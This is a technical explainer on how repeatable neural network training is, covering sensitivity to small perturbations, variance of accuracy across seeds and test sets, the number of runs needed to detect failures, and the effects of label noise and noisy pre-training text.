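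Pre-training, in which a network learns one task before someone adapts it to another, had mixed effects on how repeatable the results were after adaptation. A ResNet-50 adapted to CIFAR-10 after long pre-training on CIFAR-100 had barriers that rounded to zero for perturbations of up to 1% of the initial weights' size. Language models didn't follow this pattern. Among versions of BERT, a model for analysing text, with 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pre-training, the one with the most had the largest barriers on two of the tasks. More pre-training also reduced stability in OLMo-1B, a text generator with about a billion weights, when it was adapted to maths problems.

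The paper's title refers to chaos theory, in which the distance between two nearby paths typically grows exponentially, as in the one-weight example with h = 25. Neither the distance between the weights nor the barrier grew exponentially over training. Large and small perturbations also produced almost the same curves. The butterfly comparison therefore fits the sensitivity of training to small changes but not how the differences grow, and the growth rate over the first few steps poorly predicts the final distance.

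### Why randomness still matters later in training

Summers and Dinneen also ran a timing experiment, which seems to contradict this one. They trained networks identically up to a chosen epoch, then let one source of randomness vary for the rest of training. When the randomness began at epoch 50 of 500, the standard deviation of accuracy was nearly as high as when it was present from the start, and it fell only gradually with later starting points.

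Part of the explanation is that their randomness continued from epoch 50 onwards, so each step could add a new difference between the runs. Kwok and colleagues instead disturbed a network once and then gave both copies the same noise. To check how much this matters, they compared a single perturbation, scaled to match ordinary batch noise, with noise that continued from the same step. The continuing noise produced barriers at least as high as those from the single perturbation.

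But this can't be the whole explanation. Kwok and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which the noise also continued, and networks still became stable to it after the first few epochs. So even noise that continued from epoch 50 should have had little effect by the barrier measure.

The two groups also measured different things. Two networks in the same valley can still be different models. When ResNet-50 was transferred from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10, the barriers were zero, but the weights of the two copies finished about 39 units apart. That distance hardly changed when the perturbation was a hundred times larger. The researchers also note that networks with no barrier between them still differ internally, probably because they can perform differently on individual examples. Those differences can show up in the standard deviation of accuracy but not in the barrier.

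The most likely explanation is that the first training steps largely determine which valley a network ends up in, and later randomness determines where in the valley it stops. Neither group measured both quantities on the same runs, so this is an inference. For a release decision, it means a zero barrier between two models is not evidence that they will give a customer the same answer. It also means that controlling randomness only at the start of training won't make a run repeatable.

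### Sensitivity during language-model pre-training

Pre-training is the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict the next token across a large body of text. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) applied the copy-and-perturb method to this stage in *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*. Their main model was tiny by current standards, with 76.8 million weights and 5,000 training steps.

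The experiment used AdamW, an optimiser that keeps two running averages for every weight: m, the average of recent gradients, and v, the average of their squares. Apart from weight decay and a few small corrections, each step changes a weight by −η × m/√v, where η is the learning rate. Two copies with identical weights can therefore take different steps if their averages differ. The researchers changed the weights, m or v in one copy by a relative amount of 0.00001, then trained both copies on the same batches for another 200 steps. They measured the difference between the two copies' updates as a fraction of the size of the original copy's update. Averaged over ten checkpoints (saved states of the model), this difference was 0.505 after changing the weights, 0.507 after changing m and 0.529 after changing v. A program that saves only the weights and restarts the averages from zero will therefore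 not continue the same run.

The effect of perturbing the weights varied greatly between checkpoints. Perturbing the checkpoint from step 2,000 changed 28 of 200 answers on PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, while accuracy stayed at 56.0%. PIQA offers two answers per question, so each change either corrected an answer or made it wrong. Since accuracy stayed the same, there must have been 14 of each. Perturbing the checkpoint from step 4,000 changed no answers.

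After 200 more steps from the sensitive checkpoint, the two copies had different most likely next tokens at 35.7% of positions in a wider set of text. Their validation loss (the loss on text kept out of training) was nearly the same. Their top choices can differ this often while the losses stay similar because many predictions are close to ties. For a model's top choice to change, some token's score must move by at least half the gap between the top two. When that gap is tiny, a change that barely affects the average loss can be enough.

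An accuracy of 56% on two-answer questions is barely better than guessing, so this model probably had many near-ties, and the 28 changed answers are a poor guide to what a capable model would do. Liu and colleagues also continued pre-training a 1.5-billion-weight version of OLMo-1B. After 1,000 steps, the copies differed on 2.3% of next tokens and 0.45% of PIQA answers. Only 63.6% of their generated texts matched exactly, since texts diverge after the first different token. The peak learning rate was 40 times lower than for the small model, so the comparison can't show whether size, earlier training or the learning rate made OLMo more stable.

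In a variant of the OLMo run with a different optimiser, a relative difference of one millionth grew to between 0.02 and 0.07 within three steps, on a measure that combines changes in the weights and in the next update. After 200 steps, the difference between the updates alone was only 0.06 to 0.09. The two measures are not identical, but the results suggest that the difference grows suddenly and soon levels off, which would fit the lack of exponential growth over a whole training run.

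### Sensitivity scores as an early warning

Liu and colleagues turned this into a score that a developer can calculate at a checkpoint without training a second copy. The calculation follows a very small random change in the weights through the equations of one to three AdamW steps, then measures the relative change in the weights, the next update and the scaling that v controls. On the small model, the score ranged from 0.163 at step 4,000 to 1.116 at step 2,000, while the loss curve stayed smooth.

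The learning rate gives a better warning than the score and needs no extra measurement, because it followed a planned schedule. It was about 3.7 times as high at step 2,000 as at step 4,000. Across the ten checkpoints, the difference between the two copies' updates after 200 steps had a correlation of 0.984 with the learning rate and 0.640 with the score. In all three runs with different seeds, the checkpoint that the researchers chose as stable came at step 4,000 or later, when the learning rate was low.

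To test whether the score adds anything to the simpler measurements, the researchers predicted results for one seed from the other two, first with the learning rate, gradient size, loss and similar figures, then with the score added. Adding the score reduced the error by 6.3% for token disagreement and 4.0% for the difference in updates, but increased it by 4.1% for early growth and 3.4% for the distance between the weights. With three seeds, none of these changes is distinguishable from chance. Among checkpoints at the same step with almost the same learning rate and similar loss, those with higher scores had slightly less token disagreement at the median.

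The paper nevertheless concludes that the score predicts the sensitive periods. The score ranks the checkpoints within a run to some extent, but the evidence doesn't support using it instead of the learning rate as an early warning. A high score also wouldn't mean that the model is about to get worse, since the 28 changed PIQA answers left accuracy unchanged.

The underlying measurements are more useful for deciding where to resume an interrupted run. Restarting on different hardware changes the rounding, which may produce a noticeably different model if the checkpoint has a high learning rate. If the team has already tested the original run and wants to stay close to it, restarting from a later checkpoint with a low learning rate is safer.

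## Measuring the spread in accuracy across repeated runs

Even a one-bit change can produce a different model, so measuring the spread in accuracy requires repeated runs. Part of the spread in scores comes from the test set rather than from differences in the quality of the models.

### Setting up the runs

Measuring the spread starts with choosing which sources of randomness to vary between runs. Summers and Dinneen found that varying any single source produces roughly the full spread. Jordan repeated the test with 4,000 runs per setting and found that this result depends on how long training lasts. After 64 epochs on CIFAR-10, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.158 percentage points when only the initial weights varied and 0.160 when batch order and augmentation varied too. After four epochs, the figures were 0.38 and 0.45. Giving every source a new seed in each run avoids underestimating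 the spread and takes no extra compute.

The training data, training configuration and test set stay fixed across runs. Coakley and Gundersen used fixed software containers and deterministic routines, and checked that one epoch with the same seed gave the same accuracy on every machine. The spread they measured therefore comes from the seeds alone, though few teams need to be that strict.

The team should define a failed run before seeing any results, for example as one whose final accuracy is ten or more points below the median. The analysis should include every run, even those that collapsed, because leaving them out would hide the tail risk.

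A useful record includes the mean, the standard deviation, the best and worst runs, the skewness, the number of outliers and the accuracy on each class. Skewness is the average cubed deviation from the mean, measured in standard deviations. It is zero for a symmetrical distribution, and a negative value usually means the longer tail is on the low-accuracy side. The range from worst to best is hard to interpret without the number of runs, because more runs make extreme results more likely. For a normal distribution, the range averages about three standard deviations over ten runs and five over a hundred.

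### How many runs are enough

Suppose a fraction p of runs fail. The probability that R runs include no failure is (1 − p)ᴿ, so seeing at least one with 95% probability takes

R ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

For a failure that occurs in 5% of runs, this gives 58.4, so the team needs 59 runs. A failure that occurs in 1% of runs requires 299 runs, and confirming a limit of one bad run in a thousand would take 2,995 runs without a failure.

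By the same formula, if none of R runs fails, the team can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/R), which is roughly 3/R when R is large. With 16 runs, the number Pham and colleagues used in each setting, that upper bound is still about 17%.

| Runs | Highest plausible failure rate if none failed | True standard deviation as a multiple of the measured one |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 0.60 to 2.87 |
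| 10 | 26% | 0.69 to 1.83 |
| 16 | 17% | 0.74 to 1.55 |
| 59 | 5% | 0.85 to 1.22 |
| 100 | 3% | 0.88 to 1.16 |
| 299 | 1% | 0.93 to 1.09 |

The last column gives a 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation, assuming accuracy is normally distributed across runs. If five runs have a standard deviation of 0.2 points, the true standard deviation could be from 0.12 to 0.57 points. The uncertainty is larger if the distribution has heavy tails.

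The failure rate remains uncertain even when some runs fail. Four of the 16 LeNet5 runs collapsed, which is compatible with a true rate between 7% and 52%.

Comparing two averages can take far fewer runs than estimating a failure rate. *ReScraper* (2026) describes language models with 400 million weights, trained five times on each of two collections of web text. The average benchmark scores were 0.154 and 0.142, with standard deviations just under 0.004. Every run on the first collection scored higher than every run on the second, and a significance test gave p < 0.001. Five runs were enough because the difference between the averages was about three times the standard deviation. However, five runs without a failure would still leave a failure rate of 45% possible.

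### Separating the models from the test set

Correct and incorrect predictions on ambiguous test images don't cancel exactly, so accuracy on a finite test set would vary from run to run even if every model were equally accurate on an unlimited supply of images. Test-set variance includes this noise, but distribution-wise variance doesn't, because it measures variation in accuracy on the whole population.

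Let n be the number of test items and eᵢ the share of runs that get item i wrong. Each run gets the item either right or wrong, so the variance for that item is eᵢ(1 − eᵢ), as for a biased coin. If errors on different items are independent, the variance of the error rate is

(1/n²) Σ eᵢ(1 − eᵢ)

A larger variance means that errors tend to occur together, so some runs really are better than others. Jordan estimates the distribution-wise variance from this excess:

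σ² = n/(n − 1) × [V − (1/n²) Σ eᵢ(1 − eᵢ)]

Here V is the variance of the test error rate across runs. The estimator takes the variance in the scores, subtracts the variance that independent errors would produce, and makes a tiny correction for the size of the test set. Jordan proves that the estimator is right on average if the test items are independent draws from the population. The proof doesn't depend on how the error is measured, so the method also works for forecasts of prices or temperatures.

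Jordan trained 60,000 networks on CIFAR-10 at each of several training lengths. After 64 epochs, the standard deviation of test-set accuracy was 0.149 percentage points, and it would have been 0.145 if errors on different examples were independent. Subtracting the square of the second figure from the square of the first and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of about 0.034 points on the underlying distribution. The published figure, from unrounded data, is 0.033. For 1,000 ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet, the standard deviation was 0.118 points on the test set and 0.034 on the underlying distribution. Almost all the variation in these test scores was therefore noise from the test set.

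Networks trained for only four epochs had a standard deviation in accuracy of 0.56 points on the test set and 0.52 on the population, so most of the spread in test-set accuracy came from real differences between the networks.

The estimator can also detect a change that is barely visible in the raw scores. When Jordan doubled the learning rate from its best value, the standard deviation on the test set rose only from 0.148 to 0.168 points, but the estimated distribution-wise variance increased fivefold.

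Errors on individual photographs are also roughly independent of one another. If errors on the two ambiguous test images described earlier were independent, both images would be classified correctly in 21.97% of runs, and the measured figure was 21.83%. Among almost 50 million pairs of test images, only five deviated from independence by more than two percentage points.

That count is weaker evidence than it looks, because tiny deviations can add up. If every pair deviated by 0.01 percentage points in the same direction, the standard deviation of accuracy would be one percentage point. The estimator sums these deviations, so the figure of 0.033 is stronger evidence.

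### Why a lucky seed stays behind

Training many times and keeping the best network may add little accuracy on new data, even when the best and worst runs differ by more than a point. Jordan tested this by splitting the CIFAR-10 test set into two halves of 5,000 images and comparing each network's scores on them. Among networks trained for 64 epochs, the one that did best on the first half was no better than average on the second. The top quarter of runs on the first half beat the average on the second by 0.02 points. If the scores were roughly normal, their lead on the first half would have been about 0.26 points, so less than a tenth of it carried over.

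Because the errors are independent, a run that scores well on the first half of the images does so by chance, and its score there is almost no help in predicting its accuracy on other images. Choosing the seed with the best test score therefore inflates the reported accuracy without improving the model. After short training, however, the scores on the two halves were strongly correlated, so picking the best run did help.

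Few teams can measure a distribution-wise spread as small as 0.033 points, because separating it from zero would take roughly 3,000 runs. The estimate is a small difference between two larger numbers, and after 100 runs V is uncertain by about 14%, which is more than that difference. The estimate can also be negative, which means that any real spread is too small to detect with that many runs. With few runs, the variance for each item should use the divisor R − 1, as V does.

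A large real spread is much easier to detect. For an average error rate e on a test set of n items, independent errors can contribute a variance of at most e(1 − e)/n, and they would reach this limit only if every item were equally difficult. A measured variance well above the limit therefore points to real differences between runs, and checking for this requires only e and n.

The check leads to different conclusions about two similar-looking results from Coakley and Gundersen. Their ResNet56 networks had an average error of 7.95% on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, so independent errors could account for a standard deviation of at most 0.27 points. The measured standard deviation was 0.61 points, so about 80% or more of the variance was real. ResNet18 had a larger standard deviation, 0.93 points, on UC Merced, a set of aerial photographs. But that test set has only about 420 images, so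 independent errors could account for up to 1.38 points, and test-set noise alone might explain the whole spread.

The same method works for a single class if the calculation uses only that class's test items. It could have shown how much of the 52-point gap on camels was real, although with 21 images and 16 runs the estimate would have been very rough.

### Predicting test-set noise from the error rate

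The noise part can be forecast from a single run if the training procedure has class-wise calibration. This means that, for any class and any fraction q, among the inputs that a fraction q of repeated runs assign to that class, a fraction q belong to it. For example, among images that 30% of runs label "cat", 30% should be cats. The definition concerns the votes of many runs, not the confidence that any one network reports.

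For a task with two classes, the forecast takes four steps:

1. Take the inputs that a fraction q of runs call positive. By calibration, a fraction q of them are positive.
2. A run makes an error by calling a negative input positive, with probability (1 − q)q, or a positive input negative, with probability q(1 − q). The total is 2q(1 − q).
3. Whichever label is correct, the variance of the error on one such input is q(1 − q), exactly half its average error rate.
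4. Averaging over all inputs, the variance per item is half the overall error rate. Dividing by n gives the variance of the average over n independent items.

With a small distribution-wise variance, this leaves

test-set variance ≈ error / (2n)

For a classifier with 10% error and a test set of 2,000 items, the variance in accuracy across runs is 0.10/4,000 = 0.000025, which gives a standard deviation of 0.005, or 0.5 percentage points. The difference between two runs of the same configuration then has a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, so a gap of at least one point should appear roughly one time in six. If a developer changes a hyperparameter and runs each version once, a one-point gain is weak evidence that the change helped.

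The usual binomial formula, e(1 − e)/n, gives 0.67 points here, but it estimates how much one model's score would change on a fresh test set, not how much scores vary between runs on a fixed one. On a fixed test set, most items are easy or hard for every run, so they add little variation between runs. On ten-class CIFAR-10, Jordan found that the binomial formula overestimated the variance between runs by a factor of about 2.5.

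Jordan tested the new formula on 511 two-class tasks, one for each way of sorting the ten CIFAR-10 classes into a positive and a negative group. The predictions fitted the measured values with an R² of 0.996, where 1 is a perfect fit. But all 511 tasks use the same photographs, so they are not independent tests of the formula. A team working with very different data should test the formula on that data before relying on it.

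For k classes and n test examples, the proof gives only a lower limit on the variance in accuracy, error/(nk). On CIFAR-10, this limit corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.075 points, about half the measured 0.149. Calibration also lets us estimate error without labels, from the disagreement between runs.

### BERT-large and other real differences

The formula accounts only for noise from the test set, so it fails badly when the runs themselves differ. Jordan showed this by fine-tuning two versions of BERT (training the pre-trained models further on a smaller task) 1,000 times each. The task was to decide whether two sentences have the same meaning, with 3,668 training examples and 1,725 test examples.

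| Model | Standard deviation on the test set (points) | Standard deviation on the population (points) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.80 | 0.21 |
| BERT-large | 2.24 | 2.08 |

For BERT-base, the spread was mostly noise. The 15% of runs with the best validation scores (scores on data set aside for choosing between models) beat the average on the test set by only 0.09 points. For BERT-large, nearly all the variance was real, and test accuracy could differ between runs by more than 15 points. Rerunning the fine-tuning and keeping the model with the best validation score is therefore worthwhile for BERT-large, as earlier researchers had found. Jordan cites work by Mosbach and colleagues that suggests treating the cause of the variance with a learning-rate warm-up, longer training at a lower learning rate and a correction to the optimiser.

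Accuracy varies more across repeated runs when the test data differ from the training data. Models trained with the same configuration can therefore have similar accuracy on data like the training data but differ in accuracy on shifted data.

Fine-tuning current language models can still be unstable. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports runs that differed only in batch order and some of the initial weights. Accuracy varied between runs by roughly twice the ±3.4-point sampling error that the paper gives for its 1,000-question benchmark. If the two figures measure the same kind of interval, sampling error explains at most about a quarter of the variance between runs, even if it is independent from run to run, and the rest comes from real differences in accuracy.

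### The shape of the distribution in 186 experiments

Coakley and Gundersen examined the shape of 122 distributions of 100 runs each from their 186 experiments. The other experiments tracked how the spread changed during training.

A standard test rejected a normal distribution in 12 of 28 image classification cases and 59 of 94 time-series forecasting cases. Of the 39 strong departures from normality, 37 were in forecasting and the other two were image classification cases with ResNet56.

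Because they ran many tests, the researchers applied the Holm correction to each group of related tests. The correction multiplies the smallest p-value in a group by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. A result remains significant if its adjusted p-value and the adjusted values of all smaller p-values in the group are below 0.05.

| Finding | p-value | After correction |
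|---|---|---|
| More than half of forecasting distributions are non-normal | 0.009 | 0.027, survives |
| More than half of all distributions are non-normal | 0.042 | 0.084, fails |
| Smaller forecasting models have less spread | 1.4 × 10⁻¹³ | 2.2 × 10⁻¹², survives |
| Larger forecasting models have fewer bad outliers | 0.0035 | 0.049, survives |
| Larger image classifiers have fewer outliers | 0.004 | about 0.052, fails |
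| Forecasting models with lower error have a smaller range | 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 9.5 × 10⁻⁵, survives |
| More accurate image classifiers have a smaller range (rank correlation) | 0.049 | 0.099, fails |
| Forecasting models have more bad outliers than image classifiers | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.7 × 10⁻⁵, survives |

Some of these test results deserve less weight than the table suggests. The p-values for the two results on model size and outliers fall just on either side of 0.05, so it makes little sense to accept one and dismiss the other. The normality tests check whether more than half of the distributions are non-normal, which is an arbitrary threshold. If all 28 image distributions were normal, only one or two would be rejected by chance, but 12 were. Image results therefore also depart from normality, though usually only mildly.

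The comparisons of model size also reuse the same distributions in several pairs, so the very small p-values overstate the evidence. The researchers note that the effects come largely from the largest model, Autoformer, and the smallest, NLinear. The two models of intermediate size gave nearly balanced results.

Autoformer probably explains much of the link between average error and range too. In the published results, it had the highest average error in all 24 combinations of dataset and forecast length, and the widest range in 23 of them. Even with Autoformer included, the correlation is 0.42, so average error accounts for only about 17% of the variance in the range. Average accuracy is also a poor guide to spread in image classification. On CIFAR-10, ResNet56 was more accurate than ResNet20 but had nearly three times the standard deviation, while ResNet110 was the most accurate of the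 three and had the smallest standard deviation.

Longer training does not always narrow the spread. Over ten epochs on one set of electricity transformer data, the range of NLinear's mean absolute error (the average distance between forecast and actual value) across runs shrank from 0.019 to 0.0008, but Autoformer's range grew from 0.088 to 0.269, and its average error also grew.

NLinear produced 135 of the 266 bad outliers in forecasting, a rate of 5.6 per hundred runs. Two other forecasting models, iTransformer and TSMixer, averaged 1.1 and 1.4 per hundred, close to the 1.0 for image classifiers. The evidence suggests that the tail risk comes more from particular models than from forecasting in general.

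Many of NLinear's outliers were also harmless. In one experiment, 14 of its 100 runs counted as bad outliers, but the best and worst runs differed by only 0.0023 on an average error of 0.451. In another experiment, however, the range was 0.0608, nearly ten times the standard deviation, on an average error of 0.4277, and the skewness was 8.4. One run must therefore have been far worse than the rest, with an error about 14% above average, and a sample of only ten runs would probably have missed it.

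### Repeated pre-training of language models

Pre-training a large language model many times is usually too expensive, so most studies do it once. *SPICE* (2026) reports one seed per configuration, explains that the budget went into tuning hyperparameters instead, and cites several recent papers that do the same. Researchers who repeat the training mostly use small models.

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed such study. It extended an existing set of models to ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, for a total of 50 complete pre-training runs. Each seed also changed how the software cut the documents into training sequences. Accuracy on multiple-choice tests was generally consistent across seeds, except for two runs at the largest size that had sudden jumps in the loss and ended with unusually low accuracy.

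Two bad runs out of ten are compatible with a true rate of bad runs anywhere from about 3% to 56%. The 40 clean runs at smaller sizes don't narrow this range much, because the problem may depend on size.

Runs with similar accuracy again gave different answers. On two science tests, agreement between runs leveled off at a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If the runs chose each of four answers equally often, a kappa of 0.5 would mean that two runs gave the same answer 62.5% of the time.

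The researchers also looked for early signs of a bad run. They used statistics of the weights to sort each checkpoint into one of five states, and the two bad runs departed from the usual sequence of states well before their scores fell. At the largest size, the time spent in each state predicted final accuracy with an R² of 0.99. But two extreme runs dominated that fit, which used ten runs in total, and R² ranged from 0.03 to 0.75 at the sizes without bad runs. A reliable prediction also needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps, too late to save much computing time.

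On some tasks, the results fall into two groups. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) describes earlier work by Zhao and colleagues in which models of the same size either solved a task reliably or failed completely, depending on the seed. Larger models succeeded more often. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) suggests that a small model can't learn every skill, so the skills compete for its limited capacity and the seed influences which ones it learns. If half the runs scored 25% and half scored 65%, the average would be 45%, which is far from every run's score. Only a plot or list of the individual results would show the two groups.

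There is less evidence from larger models, and it varies by benchmark. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that accuracy on many benchmarks varied greatly across eight runs of a model with 1.3 billion weights, even when the order of the data stayed fixed. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) used three seeds with a 3-billion-weight model, and the average benchmark scores were 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5. The training method under test raised them by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points. On a grammar test, though, its effect ranged from −0.3 to +0.9, so a single run could have shown either a loss or a gain.

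To find out which benchmarks are too noisy to detect a small improvement, a team can compare scores across the last checkpoints of a single run, which takes less compute than repeating the run. *Signal and Noise* (2025) compared the variation across those checkpoints with the variation from new initial weights and from new data orders. Benchmarks that were noisy in one way tended to be noisy in the others, with R² values of 0.82 and 0.86. The checkpoints can't be used to estimate how often another seed would collapse or fail to learn a skill, because they all come from the same run.

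## The effect of weak labels and small samples

Repeated runs on one training set show how much results vary when the data stay the same, but not how the data affect the results. Weak labels and small samples can each lower average accuracy, widen the spread between runs, or both.

### The label transition matrix

A label transition matrix describes how a labelling process turns correct classes into recorded labels. The entry in row i and column j is the probability that an example of class i gets label j, so each row adds up to 1.

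Suppose a company has 1,000 support messages: 500 about logging in, 300 about passwords and 200 about billing. A simple rule labels them, with these probabilities:

| Correct class | Label "login" | Label "password" | Label "billing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Password | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Billing | 0 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

Multiplying each row by the size of its class gives the label counts. The label "password" goes to 100 login messages, 270 password messages and 10 billing messages, so only 71% of the "password" labels are correct. 93% of the "login" labels and all of the "billing" labels are correct. Overall, 14% of the labels are wrong.

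Label errors are random, or symmetric, if every wrong label is equally likely, and systematic if they favour a particular wrong label or kind of input. A transition matrix gives every example of a class the same chance of a wrong label, so it can't describe errors that depend on the input. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) therefore also considers noise in which each example has its own error probability, so that one group of people can have worse labels than another.

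A network trained on many similar examples tends to predict their most common label, so its predictions can be right even when many labels are wrong. With symmetric noise over k classes, the correct label stays the most common until the error rate reaches (k − 1)/k, which is 67% for three classes and 90% for ten. If all the errors go to one other class, the limit is 50%.

These limits assume plenty of data. Systematic errors are especially harmful in small samples. For example, with groups of five similar messages, twelve possible topics and an error rate of 20%, a wrong topic outnumbers the correct one in about 5.8% of groups if all the errors name the same wrong topic. If the errors are spread evenly over the other eleven topics, this happens in only about 0.4% of groups.

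### Clean patterns first, wrong labels later

Networks usually learn the correct patterns before they memorise the wrong labels. Correctly labelled examples of a class have features in common, so their gradients push the weights in similar directions. The gradients from random errors point in many directions and largely cancel. As the network fits the correct examples, their loss and gradients shrink, so the mislabelled examples account for a growing share of the total. The network then starts to fit those too, using details specific to each example. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (Khan and Misri, 2026) cites earlier work in which large networks fitted even arbitrary labels.

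Some data-cleaning methods rely on this order and treat a high loss as a sign of a wrong label. *Step-E* (2025) filters examples this way during training, after a warm-up period, and reports higher accuracy on images with human labelling errors. It also acknowledges that the filter can miss systematic errors that are easy to learn and may discard rare examples with correct labels. If a rule labels every message containing the word "account" as "login", the network can learn that pattern as quickly as a correct one, and the wrong labels then won't produce a high loss.

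Memorising wrong labels also affects how much networks differ from one another. *Understanding Deep Learning via Decision Boundary* (2022) trained 20 small image classifiers for 500 epochs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with 20% wrong labels, and compared their boundaries between classes. The boundaries varied more between runs while the networks were fitting the wrong labels, then less as training continued. The experiment used only one noise level, so it did not measure the effect of adding more noise.

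### Accuracy and spread at different noise levels

Bui, Yao and Wang (2026), in *GRAIN*, randomly changed 20% to 80% of the training labels in CIFAR-10 and trained two image classifiers with ten seeds at each noise level. They measured accuracy on correctly labelled test images and its spread across seeds. The table shows their results for ordinary training. The last column gives the largest standard deviation that independent errors on the 10,000 test images could produce.

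| Wrong labels | ResNet-18 accuracy and standard deviation | ResNet-32 accuracy and standard deviation | Limit for test-set noise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 86.47% ± 0.28 | 86.77% ± 0.27 | 0.34 |
| 40% | 81.91% ± 0.54 | 82.51% ± 0.73 | 0.38 |
| 60% | 73.27% ± 0.65 | 74.08% ± 0.94 | 0.44 |
| 80% | 43.51% ± 0.83 | 40.73% ± 2.21 | 0.50 |

At 20% label noise, the test set alone could explain the whole spread between seeds. At 80%, at least 64% of the variance for ResNet-18 and 95% for ResNet-32 reflects real differences between the networks. If each seed also chose a new set of wrong labels, some of those differences come from the labels rather than from training randomness.

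The spread in accuracy did not always increase with label noise. On CIFAR-100, the standard deviation for ResNet-32 rose from 0.44 points at 20% noise to 1.42 at 60%, then fell to 0.68 at 80%. The comparison has no runs with clean labels, so it doesn't measure the effect of the first 20% of label errors. Noise had a much clearer effect on average accuracy, which fell by 43 points for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, while the standard deviation rose by about half a point.

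*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* proves that label noise increases the variance of one fixed model's loss. The theorem does not establish that label noise increases the spread between training runs, which is a different quantity.

Khan and Misri compared random with systematic label errors. They used Laya, a network with about 395 million weights that reads a message and picks one of several listed answers, such as the department that should handle it. A language model had written and labelled all 2,818 training messages and 1,065 test messages. With the original labels, accuracy was 86.9%. Random errors in 10% of the training labels changed accuracy by −0.2 points (95% interval −1.7 to +1.4). Random errors in 20% lowered it by 3.4 points, and in 40% by 8.7. Replacing 20% of the labels with the wrong answer that models trained on the original labels scored highest lowered accuracy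 by 7.4 points. Khan and Misri chose those answers using the test messages, which may slightly exaggerate the drop.

Wrong labels also did more harm when there was less data. Random errors in 20% of the labels lowered the score by 5.6 points with half the training messages, compared with 3.4 points with all of them.

Each noisy setting was run only once, so the experiment did not measure how much accuracy varied between runs. Four clean runs were within 0.1 points of one another, probably by coincidence, which makes every loss look large by comparison. On the seven individual tasks in the test set, the standard deviations were between 0.6 and 2.3 points. If the tasks varied independently, the standard deviation over the whole test set would be about 0.8 points. The losses of 3.4 and 7.4 points are still too large to be explained by the choice of seed, but the effect of 10% noise remains unknown.

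### Noisy text and failed pre-training runs

In language-model pre-training, every token is the label for the text before it. A random token is therefore a wrong label, and it also corrupts the input for later predictions. In *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026) added random tokens to clean text and trained models with 480 million to 5.2 billion weights, using 20 seeds for each setting.

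A run counted as diverged if its loss stayed more than 0.5 nats per token above its lowest value so far for at least 600 consecutive steps, which excluded brief spikes. A nat is the unit of a loss calculated with natural logarithms, and an increase of 0.5 nats per token means that the model gives the correct token about 39% less probability on average.

No run on clean text diverged at any model size, but with 20 runs per size, a true failure rate of up to 14% is still plausible. For a model with 540 million weights, none of the 20 runs diverged when 30% of the tokens were random, and all of them diverged at 70%. Between those levels, the outcome depended on the seed.

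Noise tokens drawn at random from a set of only five caused more divergence than those drawn from the full vocabulary of 200,000, although it made little difference which five were used. Inserting extra tokens also caused more divergence than overwriting existing ones. An earlier study by Ru and colleagues found no divergence, possibly because it drew random tokens from the whole vocabulary.

At the same noise level, larger models diverged more often, and adding layers had a much stronger effect than widening them. A 35-layer model with 2.5 billion weights diverged in three of 20 runs (15%) with 5% noise. The difference between three and zero out of 20 would often arise by chance (p ≈ 0.23), so this result alone doesn't show that 5% noise makes divergence more likely. The increase in divergence across many noise levels and model sizes is stronger evidence.

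Among the runs that did not diverge, average loss on the clean tokens also rose as noise increased. Noise therefore raised the tail risk and worsened average performance in this experiment, but it was artificial and mostly at levels far above a few per cent.

### Separating the training sample from the seed

Even when every label is correct, a training set is only one random sample of customers or patients. *Observational Multiplicity* (2025) treats the labels as random draws too, since a second draw could give the same inputs different outcomes.

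Sampling variance is the variation caused by drawing a different training set, and seed variance is the variation between runs on the same training set. *The Onset of Variance-Limited Behavior for Networks* (2022) divides the expected squared error, when labels are correct, as follows:

error = bias² + V(data) + V(initial weights) + V(interaction)

The bias is the error left after averaging the predictions over all training sets and initial weights. The interaction covers initial weights that help on one training set and hurt on another. Even with correct labels, the interaction grew without limit in the simplified model in *Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2020), near the point where the model could just fit every training example.

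A two-way design estimates these parts by training with several seeds on each of several samples. The accuracies below are invented and assume four training sets of equal size and one fixed test set.

| Training set | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Average | Variance within the row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 82 | 84 | 82 | 4 |
| B | 86 | 85 | 84 | 85 | 1 |
| C | 79 | 78 | 77 | 78 | 1 |
| D | 81 | 83 | 85 | 83 | 4 |

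The calculation has three steps:

1. Average the variances within the rows. This gives a seed variance of 2.5, or a standard deviation of 1.6 points.
2. Calculate the variance of the four row averages, which is 8.67. Part of this comes from the seeds, because each average is based on only three runs. That part is 2.5/3 = 0.83.
3. Subtract it. The sampling variance is 7.83, or a standard deviation of 2.8 points.

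A single run on a new training set would have a variance of 7.83 + 2.5 = 10.33, and about three quarters of it would come from the sample, so the company would gain more from collecting more data than from trying more seeds.

The averages for the three seeds are 81.5, 82 and 82.5, a spread no larger than chance would produce. In this example no seed is good on every training set, so the seed variance is nearly all interaction. Noise from the finite test set also contributes to the seed variance, and the method in the previous section can estimate how much.

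Four training sets are too few to estimate the sampling variance precisely. If the results are normally distributed, the true standard deviation of the row averages could be anywhere from 0.57 to 3.7 times the measured one. Six training sets with two seeds each would give a better estimate with the same 12 runs.

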